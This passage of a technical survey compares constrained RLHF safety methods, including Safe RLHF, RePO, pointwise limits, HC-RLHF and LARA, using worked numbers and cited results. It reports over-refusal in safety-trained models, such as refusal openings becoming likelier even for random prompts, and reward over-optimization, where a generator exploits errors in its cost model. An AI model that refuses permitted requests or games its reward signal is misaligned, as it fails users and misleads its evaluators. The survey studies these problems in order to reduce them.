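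*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers some evidence that fixed weights can be competitive. It uses a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning. With the multiplier fixed at 1, the model had a higher reward than Safe RLHF's first model and a marginally higher cost. With the multiplier at 0.4, its reward was higher still and it met the limit of 0, so a multiplier of 1 had reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. However, this model started from Llama-2-7B and Safe RLHF's from the older Alpaca-7B, which could explain some of the difference between them.

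Over three rounds, Safe RLHF cut the share of responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the model's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Each round also used new preference data and newly trained reward and cost models, so these large improvements reflect the whole procedure rather than the multiplier alone.

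### One update with two categories

Suppose a developer has separate costs for violence and sexual content, and the average of each must be at most 0. Both multipliers start at 1, and the step size is 0.5.

| | Violence | Sexual content | One merged cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| Change in multiplier | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.025 |
| New multiplier | 1.15 | 0.90 | 1.025 |

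Separate multipliers put more weight on violence, the category that exceeds its limit. The shared multiplier barely changes, and it applies equally to both categories. If the same costs persisted for ten updates, the separate multipliers would reach 2.5 for violence and 0 for the other category, and the shared multiplier would reach 1.25.

If sexual content had an average cost of −0.4 instead, the merged cost would be −0.05. The shared multiplier would fall to 0.975, so the penalty on violence would weaken even though violence was over its limit.

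Safe RLHF trains its cost model on labels that mark a response as unsafe if it is harmful in any of 14 categories. For a single response, this rule is stricter than averaging a separate score for each category would be. The algorithm merges the categories later, when it averages the cost over prompts about every kind of harm and updates one multiplier.

*Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) tested the three released Safe RLHF models by category. It drew 68 prompts from each of 66 categories in SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, and classified the responses with MD-Judge, a safety classifier. The models were safer overall than the starting model but still weak in some categories, especially adult content. Only the second-round model was adequately safe on every topic, and it was less helpful than the model it started from.

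The weakness would have been hard to predict, because the starting model wasn't especially bad on adult content and the training data on that topic was neither scarce nor unusually poor. Removing the 2% of training pairs whose labels MD-Judge most clearly contradicted made the model safer, but the trade-off between safety and helpfulness stayed about the same.

Tran and colleagues then tried to make responses about adult content safer by strengthening safety training as a whole. They used the method of *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which trains for helpfulness first and safety second. Increasing the weight on safety relative to the KL penalty made these responses safer but often made the model less helpful, and at the extreme the model sometimes produced garbled text. A single multiplier has the same drawback, because raising it for one category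 raises it for all of them.

Part of the lost helpfulness came from a general tendency to refuse. After safety training, words that begin a refusal became more likely even when the prompt was random tokens. Subtracting this bias during generation made the model more helpful and kept it about as safe.

### One limit per category

The Lagrangian extends directly to k categories, each with its own average cost Jᵢ, limit bᵢ and multiplier λᵢ:

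L = J_R − λ₁(J₁ − b₁) − … − λₖ(Jₖ − bₖ)

Each multiplier changes with the violation in its own category. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) credit two studies with extending Safe RLHF in this direction. One of them, *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers several costs. According to Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, it calculates the multipliers repeatedly instead of once.

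The other, *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026), sets a separate constraint for each category of harm. According to the paper, applying a single safety score uniformly to every pair of responses produces a model that looks safe on average but remains relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. Its version of DPO gives each category its own safety margin, which adapts during training.

Separate multipliers still affect each other's categories. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) derives how the ideal generator changes with the multipliers. If hᵢ is a safety score that must stay above a minimum, then

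change in average hᵢ per unit of λⱼ = Cov(hᵢ, hⱼ) / β

where β is the strength of the KL penalty and, as in the covariance law for training steps, the covariance is an average over prompts. Raising a category's own multiplier can't lower its score, but it lowers the score of any category with a negative covariance. That category's multiplier then rises in response. If two classifiers measure the same thing, many pairs of multipliers give the same generator, and the individual values mean little.

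It may also be impossible to meet all the limits at once. In the earlier example, one answer fails only self-harm and the other passes only self-harm. A generator that gives the first answer with probability q has pass rates of q for violence and sexual content and 1 − q for self-harm, so it can't reach 60% on all three. The multipliers would keep rising until helpfulness had almost no effect on training. This rise is at least a visible warning, whereas a weighted sum would produce a compromise without showing that a requirement had failed.

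The study's experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF reversed the usual roles, maximizing safety under a single limit requiring average helpfulness above −0.6473. The generator chose between two candidate responses per prompt. In training, its helpfulness score rose from −0.8867 to −0.6479, just short of the minimum, and its safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. On test prompts it met the minimum. The experiment supports the multiplier calculation, but it doesn't test conflicts among several limits.

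Sampling noise is another difficulty. A batch of 128 prompts spread evenly over 14 categories gives about nine responses per category. If the cost has a standard deviation of 1, the average for one category has a standard error of about 0.33, which is larger than the violation of 0.3 in the worked example. Separate multipliers therefore need larger batches or averages over many batches, especially for rare harms.

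### Limits where a score stops tracking quality

A limit can also prevent over-optimization. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied rewards that combine several simpler reward models. Beyond some point, a higher score from one of these models no longer means a better output. The researchers used Lagrange multipliers as adjustable weights to keep each score within the range where it is a good proxy for quality, and reported that this improved performance in evaluation.

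*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one way to find that point for a version of the method with one reward model. The researchers trained generators to maximize the reward without a KL penalty and plotted the results against the scores of a more trusted "gold" model. They then trained a generator to reach the chosen reward while moving as little as possible from its starting point. Moskovitz and colleagues also proposed a search that finds the points during a single training run.

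Suppose human reviewers see real improvement as a safety classifier's average harm score falls from 0.20 to 0.05, but only blander answers as it falls further to 0.01. A limit of 0.05 would remove the incentive to push the score any lower, while a weighted sum would keep rewarding further reductions. To choose the limit, the developer needs a measure of harm more reliable than the classifier, such as human labels.

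The original method allows multipliers between −1 and 1. A negative multiplier pushes a score back down after it has overshot its target. For safety, this would mean rewarding outputs that the classifier scores as more harmful, so keeping multipliers at or above zero, as Safe RLHF does, seems wiser.

### Why the multiplier can swing

The multiplier equals its starting value plus α times the sum of all past violations, unless it hits zero. After average harm has been over the limit for a long time, the multiplier stays high until an equal amount of slack has accumulated, and by then the generator may have become overcautious.

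Suppose a generator trained without a KL penalty chooses between a harmful answer with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe one with a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. A limit of 0 on the average cost allows the harmful answer up to half the time. Each training step adds 1 − 2λ to the log-odds of the harmful answer, then adds half the average cost to the multiplier λ.

| Steps taken | Share of harmful answers | Multiplier |
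|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.94 |
| 7 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.15 |

The multiplier passes its balanced value of 0.5 at the second step, but the harmful share doesn't fall below half until the fifth. Averaged over the first nine steps, the share is almost exactly 50%, so the limit holds on average over training. But the developer has to release one generator, and the one from step 3 gives the harmful answer 81% of the time. A KL penalty would dampen the swings. Halving both step sizes would slow them, but the harmful share would still peak at about 82%.

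The stepwise-alignment paper calls Safe RLHF more complex and unstable than ordinary RLHF, because the generator and the multiplier train at the same time. The 2025 study of over-optimization found a related problem in Moskovitz and colleagues' method, which keeps the multipliers within range using a smooth function, tanh. This made the multipliers react slowly and stay high for too long after the generator had met its target, so the study replaced tanh with a simple cut-off at −1 and 1. The Lagrangian method in Lu and Jiang's comparison also finished one test far short of its limit on conciseness.

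*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the swings theoretically. It sets a separate minimum for each constrained objective and proves convergence for the final generator, rather than for an average over the generators produced during training.

### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, dropped the multiplier updates and trained on

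J_R − λ max(J_C, 0)

with λ fixed. Here J_C is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Above the limit, this is a weighted sum with weight λ. Below it, the penalty vanishes and only helpfulness counts, apart from the usual KL penalty.

According to the theorem, the best generator under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the absolute value of the reward. A generator that meets the limit incurs no penalty, so breaking the limit improves the objective only if the extra reward is larger than the penalty. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.1, λ must be at least 100. If rewards can be negative, though, the extra reward can be as large as 2R_max, so the required weight doubles to 200.

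In practice, Pandit and colleagues used a moderate fixed weight and didn't calculate R_max, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best generator. The limit still applies to the average, and they argue that enforcing it on every sample would make training brittle. The penalty is also a source of instability, because the weight on cost jumps between 0 and λ whenever the average crosses the limit.

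Pandit and colleagues also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. The original model learns partly from rankings, so when two harmless responses are compared, training pushes the less cautious one toward a higher cost. Five responses to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and the researchers show that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In one of their examples, the original model gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to a response that advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith, while the classifier gave it 0.05. They report about 92% agreement between the classifier and human judgements.

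Human evaluators preferred the new method's responses in about 60% of comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which is equivalent to the reported gain of 70 Elo points. The method changed both the penalty and the cost model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the fixed penalty contributed.

The evidence on cost models also conflicts. Dai and colleagues tried using the raw scores of a safety classifier as the cost and found them much less effective at reducing harm than their combination of rankings and labels. The classifiers and training data differed between the studies, so the conflicting results may come from differences in the quality of particular classifiers. Training with both cost models under both kinds of penalty would help settle this.

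### Setting the multiplier without retraining

A developer can apply the same trade-off to a frozen generator. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, a method that finds a multiplier λ using a small set of prompts, then scores new responses by R − λC as the model generates them.

The calculation uses the distribution that maximizes the reward R − λC under a KL penalty. As λ rises, the average cost under this distribution falls or stays the same, so a binary search can find the λ at which it equals the limit. LARA samples several responses to each calibration prompt from the frozen model and estimates the average cost by reweighting them, so it doesn't have to generate new ones for each value of λ.

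This example uses the same two answers as the previous one, with β = 1 and a stricter limit of −0.5, which allows the harmful answer up to a quarter of the time. The frozen generator gives each answer half the time. A search for λ between 0 and 4 first tries 2, which gives an average cost of −0.91, lower than necessary. It then tries 1, which gives −0.46 and exceeds the limit, and eventually settles near 1.05. If the developer changes the limit, the search can run again on the same samples.

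Chittepu and colleagues combined the score with several ways of generating text. It worked best with best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. They report a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, approaching that of models fine-tuned directly on preferences. They describe the multiplier as a heuristic when LARA steers individual tokens, because the calculation applies to complete responses.

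Best-of-N also only approximates the ideal distribution. At λ = 1.05, the safe answer scores 1.05 and the harmful one −0.05, so the generator returns the harmful answer only if all N samples are harmful. With N = 4, that happens 6% of the time instead of the intended 25%. This error makes the system safer than intended, but a multiplier slightly below 0.5 would make best-of-N favor the harmful answer. A developer should measure the average cost of the responses the system actually returns, preferably on prompts like those its users send, since Chittepu and colleagues warn that calibration may not carry over to different prompts.

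LARA has one cost and one multiplier, so it can hide a weak category just as Safe RLHF does. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) calibrates each category separately for steering during generation. A category's score is how much closer the language model's internal state is to the average of unsafe examples than to the average of safe ones. The method sets each threshold so that only a small, chosen share of safe examples exceeds it, and sets the scale from the gap between safe and unsafe examples. A score that is normal for harmless medical text can therefore count as safe in one category even if the same score would count as unsafe in another.

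## Limits that hold for each prompt

A limit on the average harm score lets safe answers offset harmful ones. Suppose a generator's answers to nine prompts each score −1, and its answer to a tenth scores +5. The average is −0.4, which meets a limit of 0. If the developer counts every negative score as zero before averaging, the average is 0.5, and the generator exceeds the limit.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this effect safety compensation. To show that it matters in practice, they chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below 0, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average cost made the model no safer on these prompts.

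### Counting only the positive costs

Their remedy, rectified policy optimization (RePO), maximizes

average of [ R − λ max(C, 0) ]

with the usual KL penalty, where R is the helpfulness reward and C the cost of a single response. An average of numbers that can't be negative is zero only if all of them are zero, so driving the average of max(C, 0) to zero means making every response safe.

The formula looks much like the fixed penalty of Pandit and colleagues, λ max(J_C, 0), but they average the costs and then set a negative result to 0, while RePO sets each negative cost to 0 before averaging. In the example with ten prompts, their penalty is 0 and RePO's is 0.5λ.

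A developer with several classifiers also has to choose whether to take the positive part before or after adding the costs. If a response has a cost of −2 for violence and +1 for sexual content, the sum is −1, which RePO would count as safe. Taking the positive part of each cost first gives a sum of 1. Peng and colleagues used a single cost model for all kinds of harm, so they didn't have to make this choice.

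After each batch, RePO adds a multiple of the average positive cost to λ. Since that average is never negative, λ never falls. Peng and colleagues stress that λ isn't a Lagrange multiplier. The usual theory of Lagrange multipliers assumes that some generator can get strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero and the measured quantity can't be negative. A language model that samples its words gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so the average positive cost never reaches zero and λ would grow indefinitely. The researchers capped it at 15 for one model and 80 for another.

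In practice, the algorithm splits each batch into safe responses, which train the generator on helpfulness alone, and unsafe ones, which train it on (helpfulness − λ × cost) / (1 + λ). Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the two groups on the same scale. Because cost is ignored for safe responses, making one more cautious to lower its cost from −1 to −10 doesn't improve its training score. Under an average limit, that extra caution could offset a harmful answer elsewhere.

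### RePO against Safe RLHF

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF and with RePO on three sets of prompts, repeating each run five times. Late in training, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with RePO.

They also compared finished models. The helpfulness column gives the change in average reward from the starting model. The last column gives GPT-4o's judgments, mostly on a different set of prompts that includes malicious instructions and requests for hateful text.

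| Model | Training | Helpfulness | Average cost | Safe responses, cost model | Safe responses, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Starting model | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Starting model | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

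The smaller model trained with Safe RLHF is an example of compensation. Its average cost was almost 7 points below the limit, yet nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe. RePO was safer in every comparison and also more helpful, which fits the idea that an average limit makes models cautious on prompts that don't need it.

The fourth and fifth columns were computed with the same cost model that supplied the training signal, so a method that exploits the model's mistakes scores better than it should. Evaluation with GPT-4o gave the same ranking but still rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe, so RePO did not meet its aim of making every response safe.

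Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the positive part alone, since it is the main difference between the algorithms. But for Alpaca-7B they used a model released by Safe RLHF's developers, and on the smaller model they trained RePO with a learning rate 2.5 times Safe RLHF's. RePO also reached a lower average cost in both cases, so Safe RLHF with a stricter limit, say −12 instead of 0, might have done as well. Peng and colleagues didn't try this, but another study tried something similar.

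### One multiplier for each training example

Hounie and colleagues also use Lagrange multipliers, but with one for each training example. They minimize an average loss subject to a separate limit on every example, called a pointwise constraint. An easy example's multiplier soon drops to near zero, while a difficult example gets as much weight as it needs. With 12,000 examples, this means storing 12,000 extra numbers, which is tiny compared with the size of the model. In the one task where the researchers timed it, training took no longer than with a single multiplier.

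An ordinary Lagrangian has two weaknesses here. For neural networks, finding the best multipliers doesn't guarantee a model that meets the limits. The weight on an example also depends only on past violations, so it can be far too low when a large violation first appears. Hounie and colleagues therefore use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty. If vᵢ is the amount by which example i exceeds its limit (negative if it is within the limit), the effective weight on the example becomes

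max(0, λᵢ + 2αvᵢ)

where α is a constant. With λᵢ = 0.5 and α = 1, an example that exceeds its limit by 0.3 has a weight of 1.1 straight away. One that is 0.1 inside the limit has a weight of 0.3, and one that is 0.25 or more inside has no weight at all. The weight responds to the present violation as well as the accumulated ones, which should also dampen the swings that a slow multiplier can cause.

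In their test on ranking search results, the augmented version was more accurate than the ordinary one and much less sensitive to the step size used to update the multipliers. Across three step sizes, its score on the main accuracy measure stayed between 0.72 and 0.74, while the ordinary version's score ranged from 0.71 at best to 0.49 at worst.

Some examples can't meet their limit without ruining the model, for instance because two nearly identical prompts have opposite labels. Their multipliers would keep rising. Hounie and colleagues let the training procedure loosen the limit on example i by an amount uᵢ, at a price of β times the average of uᵢ². In the ordinary Lagrangian, the best choice is

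uᵢ = λᵢ / (2β)

so the examples that are most expensive to satisfy get the most relief. With β = 10, an example whose multiplier settles at 4 gets 0.2. Because the price is squared, one large exception costs more than several small ones with the same total. A rule that simply exempted 1% of examples would put no bound on how badly those examples could fail.

### The safety experiment

The safety test used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had first trained to follow instructions. The objective was to stay close to that model on harmless instructions. The probability of a standard refusal had to be above one threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another for every safe prompt. Training did not use a classifier to score the harm in answers.

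They measured the tail by conditional value at risk, the average loss among the worst 5% of test examples. (In the example with ten prompts, the average loss among the worst 10% is 5.) The measured value was 0.32 with a fixed penalty, 0.31 with an average limit and 0.09 with pointwise limits. They tried only one size of fixed penalty in this experiment, so the first figure is little evidence of what a better choice could achieve.

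The next table shows how the models behaved. GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to harmless instructions with the starting model's, so a win rate of 50% means no loss of quality. The last column comes from Safe RLHF's cost model on a separate set of prompts.

| Training | Win rate | Unsafe prompts refused | Responses judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
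| Average limit, loose | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average limit, medium | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Average limit, strict | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Pointwise limits | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Pointwise, relaxed with β = 20 | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Pointwise, relaxed with β = 10 | 48.4% | 49.3% | 61.2% |

The model trained with the strict average limit and the one trained with pointwise limits both refused almost all unsafe prompts. The pointwise model lost 5 points of win rate, and the average-limit model lost 9. The two were equally safe on both measures, so the gain from pointwise limits at this level was in helpfulness. Hounie and colleagues give no error bars for the win rates, and a 4-point difference isn't large.

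They attribute the difference to how far each model had moved from the starting model, but their figures for this are inconsistent. One table gives a divergence of 5 for the model with the strict average limit, and another gives 0.17, which is only slightly more than the pointwise model's 0.15.

Relaxing the pointwise limits recovered some quality but reduced refusals. At about 70% refusal, the relaxed model had a better win rate than the model with the medium average limit, but the cost model classified fewer of its responses as harmless (76.6% compared with 88.0%). The advantage of pointwise limits is less clear once the developer loosens them.

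### Why a stricter average left the tail

The ranking test shows most directly the effect of tightening an average limit. A model scored ten passages for each search query. The correct passage had to score higher than every wrong one by a set margin, and among the wrong ones the model was supposed to prefer shorter passages. The figures below are the amounts by which test examples exceeded the limit, so negative numbers mean they were below it.

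| Training | All examples, average | Worst 5%, average |
|---|---|---|
| Average limit, loosest | −59 | 112 |
| Average limit, strictest | −155 | 145 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 0.1 | −74 | 224 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 1 | −162 | 112 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | −185 | 21 |
| Pointwise limits | −4 | 1.5 |

Tightening the average limit moved the average example almost 100 points further inside it, while the worst examples got slightly worse. When all examples share one multiplier, an extra point of margin counts the same on an easy example as on a hard one. Scores have no upper bound, so the model can meet any average limit by widening margins that are already wide. Under pointwise limits, surplus margin on one example can't make up for a shortfall on another.

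Hounie and colleagues conclude that larger fixed penalties don't reduce large violations either, but in their results a penalty weight of 10 cut the tail of violations from 112 to 21. That weight also made the preference for short passages nearly irrelevant, and its loss rose to 81, compared with 1.3 under pointwise limits.

How much of this applies to safety depends on the kind of score. Safe RLHF's cost has no lower bound, so one answer at −20 can offset four at +5. A harm probability can't go below 0, which restricts the offsetting but doesn't prevent it. A limit of 0.05 on the average probability still allows one prompt in 20 to produce harm with probability 1.

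The study's pointwise training both ignores surplus safety, as RePO does, and gives each example its own weight. The study includes no run with a single shared weight on the positive violations, so it doesn't show whether thousands of separate multipliers are necessary. If a shared weight did nearly as well, most developers would prefer it, because it needs no list of fixed examples and works on whatever the generator produces.

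### When the classifier is wrong about one prompt

Pointwise limits are more sensitive to isolated labelling errors than average limits are. Suppose a labeller has marked a question about killing a frozen computer process as violent. An average limit lets the model answer the question and compensate on other prompts, but a pointwise limit raises the weight on that question until the model refuses it. With 12,000 examples and 2% of the labels wrong, 240 prompts would teach the model the opposite of the policy.

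Hounie and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only examples that more than two crowdworkers had judged and on which all of them agreed. They also used only three categories: violence, financial crime and privacy violations. These precautions are sensible, but they remove the ambiguous prompts, where a real policy is hardest to apply. Loosening limits in exchange for a penalty also helps with wrong labels, but this method doesn't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that is hard to satisfy. Both have high multipliers, so the limit for a truly dangerous prompt that resembles many harmless ones would also be loosened.

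RePO has a related problem with noisy scores. Errors in both directions cancel in a plain average, but not after negative costs are set to zero. Suppose a generator's responses all have a true cost of −0.5, and the cost model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average measured cost is still −0.5, but the average positive part is 0.20, so λ rises although every response is safe. The true cost would have to fall to about −2 before the average positive part dropped to 0.01. A less accurate classifier therefore makes the generator more cautious.

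Over-refusal is therefore the side effect to watch for, but there is little evidence on it. Peng and colleagues tested mainly on prompts about safety and measured helpfulness with a reward model. Hounie and colleagues addressed the problem directly by including a limit on refusing safe prompts, but they report only the win rate on ordinary instructions. Neither study reports a refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous, where over-refusal would be most likely.

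Each multiplier is also tied to a training example, so a new user's prompt has none. Protection on new prompts therefore depends on the model generalizing, which it doesn't always do. In an early attempt on PKU-SafeRLHF, pointwise limits changed the model's behavior on the training examples but had almost no effect on the test examples. The researchers then built the filtered dataset used for the results above, so the 0.09 comes from the more favorable of two datasets.

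### A guarantee about the average

A generator can also meet a limit on its training prompts but break it on new ones because the training sample happened to be unrepresentative. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this with HC-RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. The developer chooses an acceptable risk δ, such as 10%, and the probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the limit is at most δ.

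It first divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, the limit is deliberately pessimistic:

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ

where τ is the limit, and K is larger when δ or the amount of data is small. The finished model then answers the m test prompts. If s is the standard deviation of those costs, the upper bound on the true average is roughly

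average cost on the test prompts + t × s/√m

with t about 1.3 for δ = 10%. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer has to collect more data, loosen the limit or keep the old model. The theory counts this outcome as safe, although an old model that had no safety training may well be worse than the rejected one.

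The guarantee covers the average cost, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. A generator with a cost of −1 on 90% of prompts and +5 on the other 10% has a standard deviation of 1.8, and with 1,000 test prompts the bound is about −0.33. The generator passes with high confidence even though it gives a harmful answer to one prompt in ten. The pessimistic term discourages a wide spread of costs during training, but unusually safe answers also add to that spread, and K shrinks as the dataset grows.

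The guarantee also depends on the cost model's scores being correct and on users sending the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may rephrase their requests and that rare harmful prompts may become common. Such changes are likely for any public chatbot, so a developer would have to repeat the test regularly on recent prompts.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. That is just about enough to rule out a true failure rate above 10%. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials show that pessimistic training worked, not how well the test catches a bad model.

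In a second experiment, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model once at each of five limits. Both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful in 55 of 100 cases and Safe RLHF's more helpful in 30. It rated HC-RLHF's answers less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's less harmful in 29.

The studies of RePO, pointwise limits and HC-RLHF used models with at most about 7 billion parameters. A larger model might better distinguish dangerous prompts from similar harmless ones, which would make separate limits easier to meet, but nobody has measured this.

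### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the single average with a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. For every cost t, the share of the trained generator's responses with a cost above t must be no larger than the reference model's share.

Suppose the reference model has a cost of 0 on 95% of prompts and +5 on the rest, an average of 0.25. The generator from the opening example has a better average, −0.4, but 10% of its responses have a cost of +5. It breaks the condition at every t from 0 up to 5, so the method would penalize it, while a limit on the average cost would not. If a generator meets the condition, the average cost of its worst 5% of responses can't be higher than the reference's, and the same holds for any other percentage. The developer therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how large a tail to control.

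Chittepu and colleagues describe LARA as using optimal transport, which measures how much one distribution would have to shift to match another. For single numbers such as costs, this amounts to sorting the values from each distribution and comparing them rank by rank.

Dominance limits the tail only relative to the reference model. If the reference gives a harmful answer to one prompt in ten, a generator that does the same can still meet the condition, so a developer who wants an absolute limit has to add one. Sorting the costs also removes the link between each cost and its prompt. A generator could replace dangerous answers about weapons with answers about self-harm that have the same costs, and the distribution would not change. Applying the condition separately to each classifier's scores would detect this change, but the tail for each kind of harm would have to be estimated from the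 few responses that fall in it.

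## From a written safety requirement to an objective

A developer should write down the safety requirement before choosing a merging rule, because a limit on average harm, a limit on harm for every prompt and a comparison with a reference model meet different requirements. The table covers five possible requirements.

| Requirement | Objective | Numbers the developer needs | Effect of a plain average |
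|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total harm | The sum of the harm probabilities, averaged over users' prompts | Calibrated scores and a realistic mix of prompts | The same, if all harms count equally |
| No category above a set rate | Helpfulness, with a separate limit on each category | The limits and each classifier's error rates | Low rates elsewhere can hide one high rate |
| No single output harmful in any way | Helpfulness if every classifier passes the output, otherwise a fixed penalty | A pass mark for each classifier | An output that is bad on one criterion can score well |
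| Graver harms count more | A sum weighted by severity | How many mild violations are as bad as one grave one | Grave and mild harms count the same |
| Strictness chosen by the deployer | A reward that depends on the text of the deployer's policy | Pairs of policies whose order of strictness is known | Every deployer gets the same definitions |

A plain average is the right choice for minimizing total harm if every violation counts equally. But the mix of training prompts also affects the weighting. If violent requests make up 20% of training prompts and 1% of what users send, they get 20 times as much weight in training as they would if the prompts matched actual use.

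A limit on a rate concerns real violations, whereas a classifier only counts its own flags. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are violent, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 1.09% of all outputs, so the generator seems to break a limit of 0.5% when its true rate is a fifth of that. The correction is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

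For rare harms, this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the developer believed that rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would double to 0.21%. Checking by hand also takes a lot of work, since people would have to review about 3,000 outputs and find no violations to be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 0.1%.

The requirement "No single output harmful in any way" allows no trade-offs, so a veto like the one Song and colleagues used fits it better than any sum. Training can only approximately meet this requirement, however.

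Severity weights must specify how much worse one harm is than another, as well as which is worse. Suppose one grave violation is as bad as 100 mild ones. An output with probabilities of 0.30 for the mild harm and 0.002 for the grave one has a weighted harm of 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. For an output with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.005, the total is 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55, so the first output is better, although the second would be far better by a plain average. The weight also magnifies classifier errors, so an error of 0.002 in the grave harm's probability matters as much as an error of 0.20 in the mild harm's, and few classifiers are that accurate near zero.

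The position paper *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recommends constraints or a strict order of priority where hard priorities apply. A strict order needs thresholds because two outputs almost never have exactly the same probability of the gravest harm. Without a probability that counts as low enough, the milder harms would almost never affect the choice.

### Strictness in the text of the policy

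A game studio that wants to allow blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs needs a different definition of a violation. Lowering the weight on violence would reduce the penalty for all violent content, including severed limbs.

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a reward model, CSRM, that reads the deployer's policy along with the conversation. The policy lists categories of harm, each with a written guideline. CSRM gives probabilities to the answers "safe" and "unsafe", and the log of their ratio,

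r = ln[P(safe) / P(unsafe)]

is its safety score for the response. If the deployer rewrites a guideline, the score changes without any retraining of the reward model. The generator does need retraining to follow the new rewards.

To teach CSRM about strictness, the researchers used real conversations and varied the policies. A language model listed subcategories of each harm, such as severed body parts under violence, and ranked them by repeatedly picking the most severe one left. It then wrote guidelines that forbid the top few subcategories and allow the rest. A guideline that forbids the top five should be stricter than one that forbids the top two.

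Language models don't always follow such instructions, so the team tested each pair of guidelines on up to 200 conversations that violated the category. They kept a pair only if they could be 95% confident that more than 95% of the conversations a classifier flags under the lenient guideline would also be flagged under the strict one. This requires at least 59 conversations flagged under the lenient guideline if all of them are also flagged under the strict one, or 93 if there is one exception. A guideline that forbids only the rarest and most serious content may flag too few conversations to qualify, so the training pairs probably teach CSRM least about the worst harms. The test also accepts two guidelines that mean the same thing. When two of the researchers checked 100 of the accepted pairs by hand, 85% had the intended order.

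For each pair, CSRM scores the same response under both policies and trains on the loss

−ln σ(r under the lenient policy − r under the strict policy − m)

where σ is the sigmoid function and m is a minimum gap. With m = 0, the loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.37 if the lenient one is higher by 0.8. (The paper prints the two policies the other way round, which would teach the model to score responses higher under stricter rules. Its measured scores go in the intended direction.) CSRM also trains on ordinary safe and unsafe labels, including some for policies with categories added or removed.

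In a test on a smaller model, raising the required gap m from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy on unfamiliar policies from 0.890 to 0.757. Jiang and colleagues explain that their data shows which guideline is stricter but not by how much, so a fixed gap is too strong a requirement. Mu and colleagues also use a fixed gap between ranked responses to fit their weights.

### What CSRM learned from the policies

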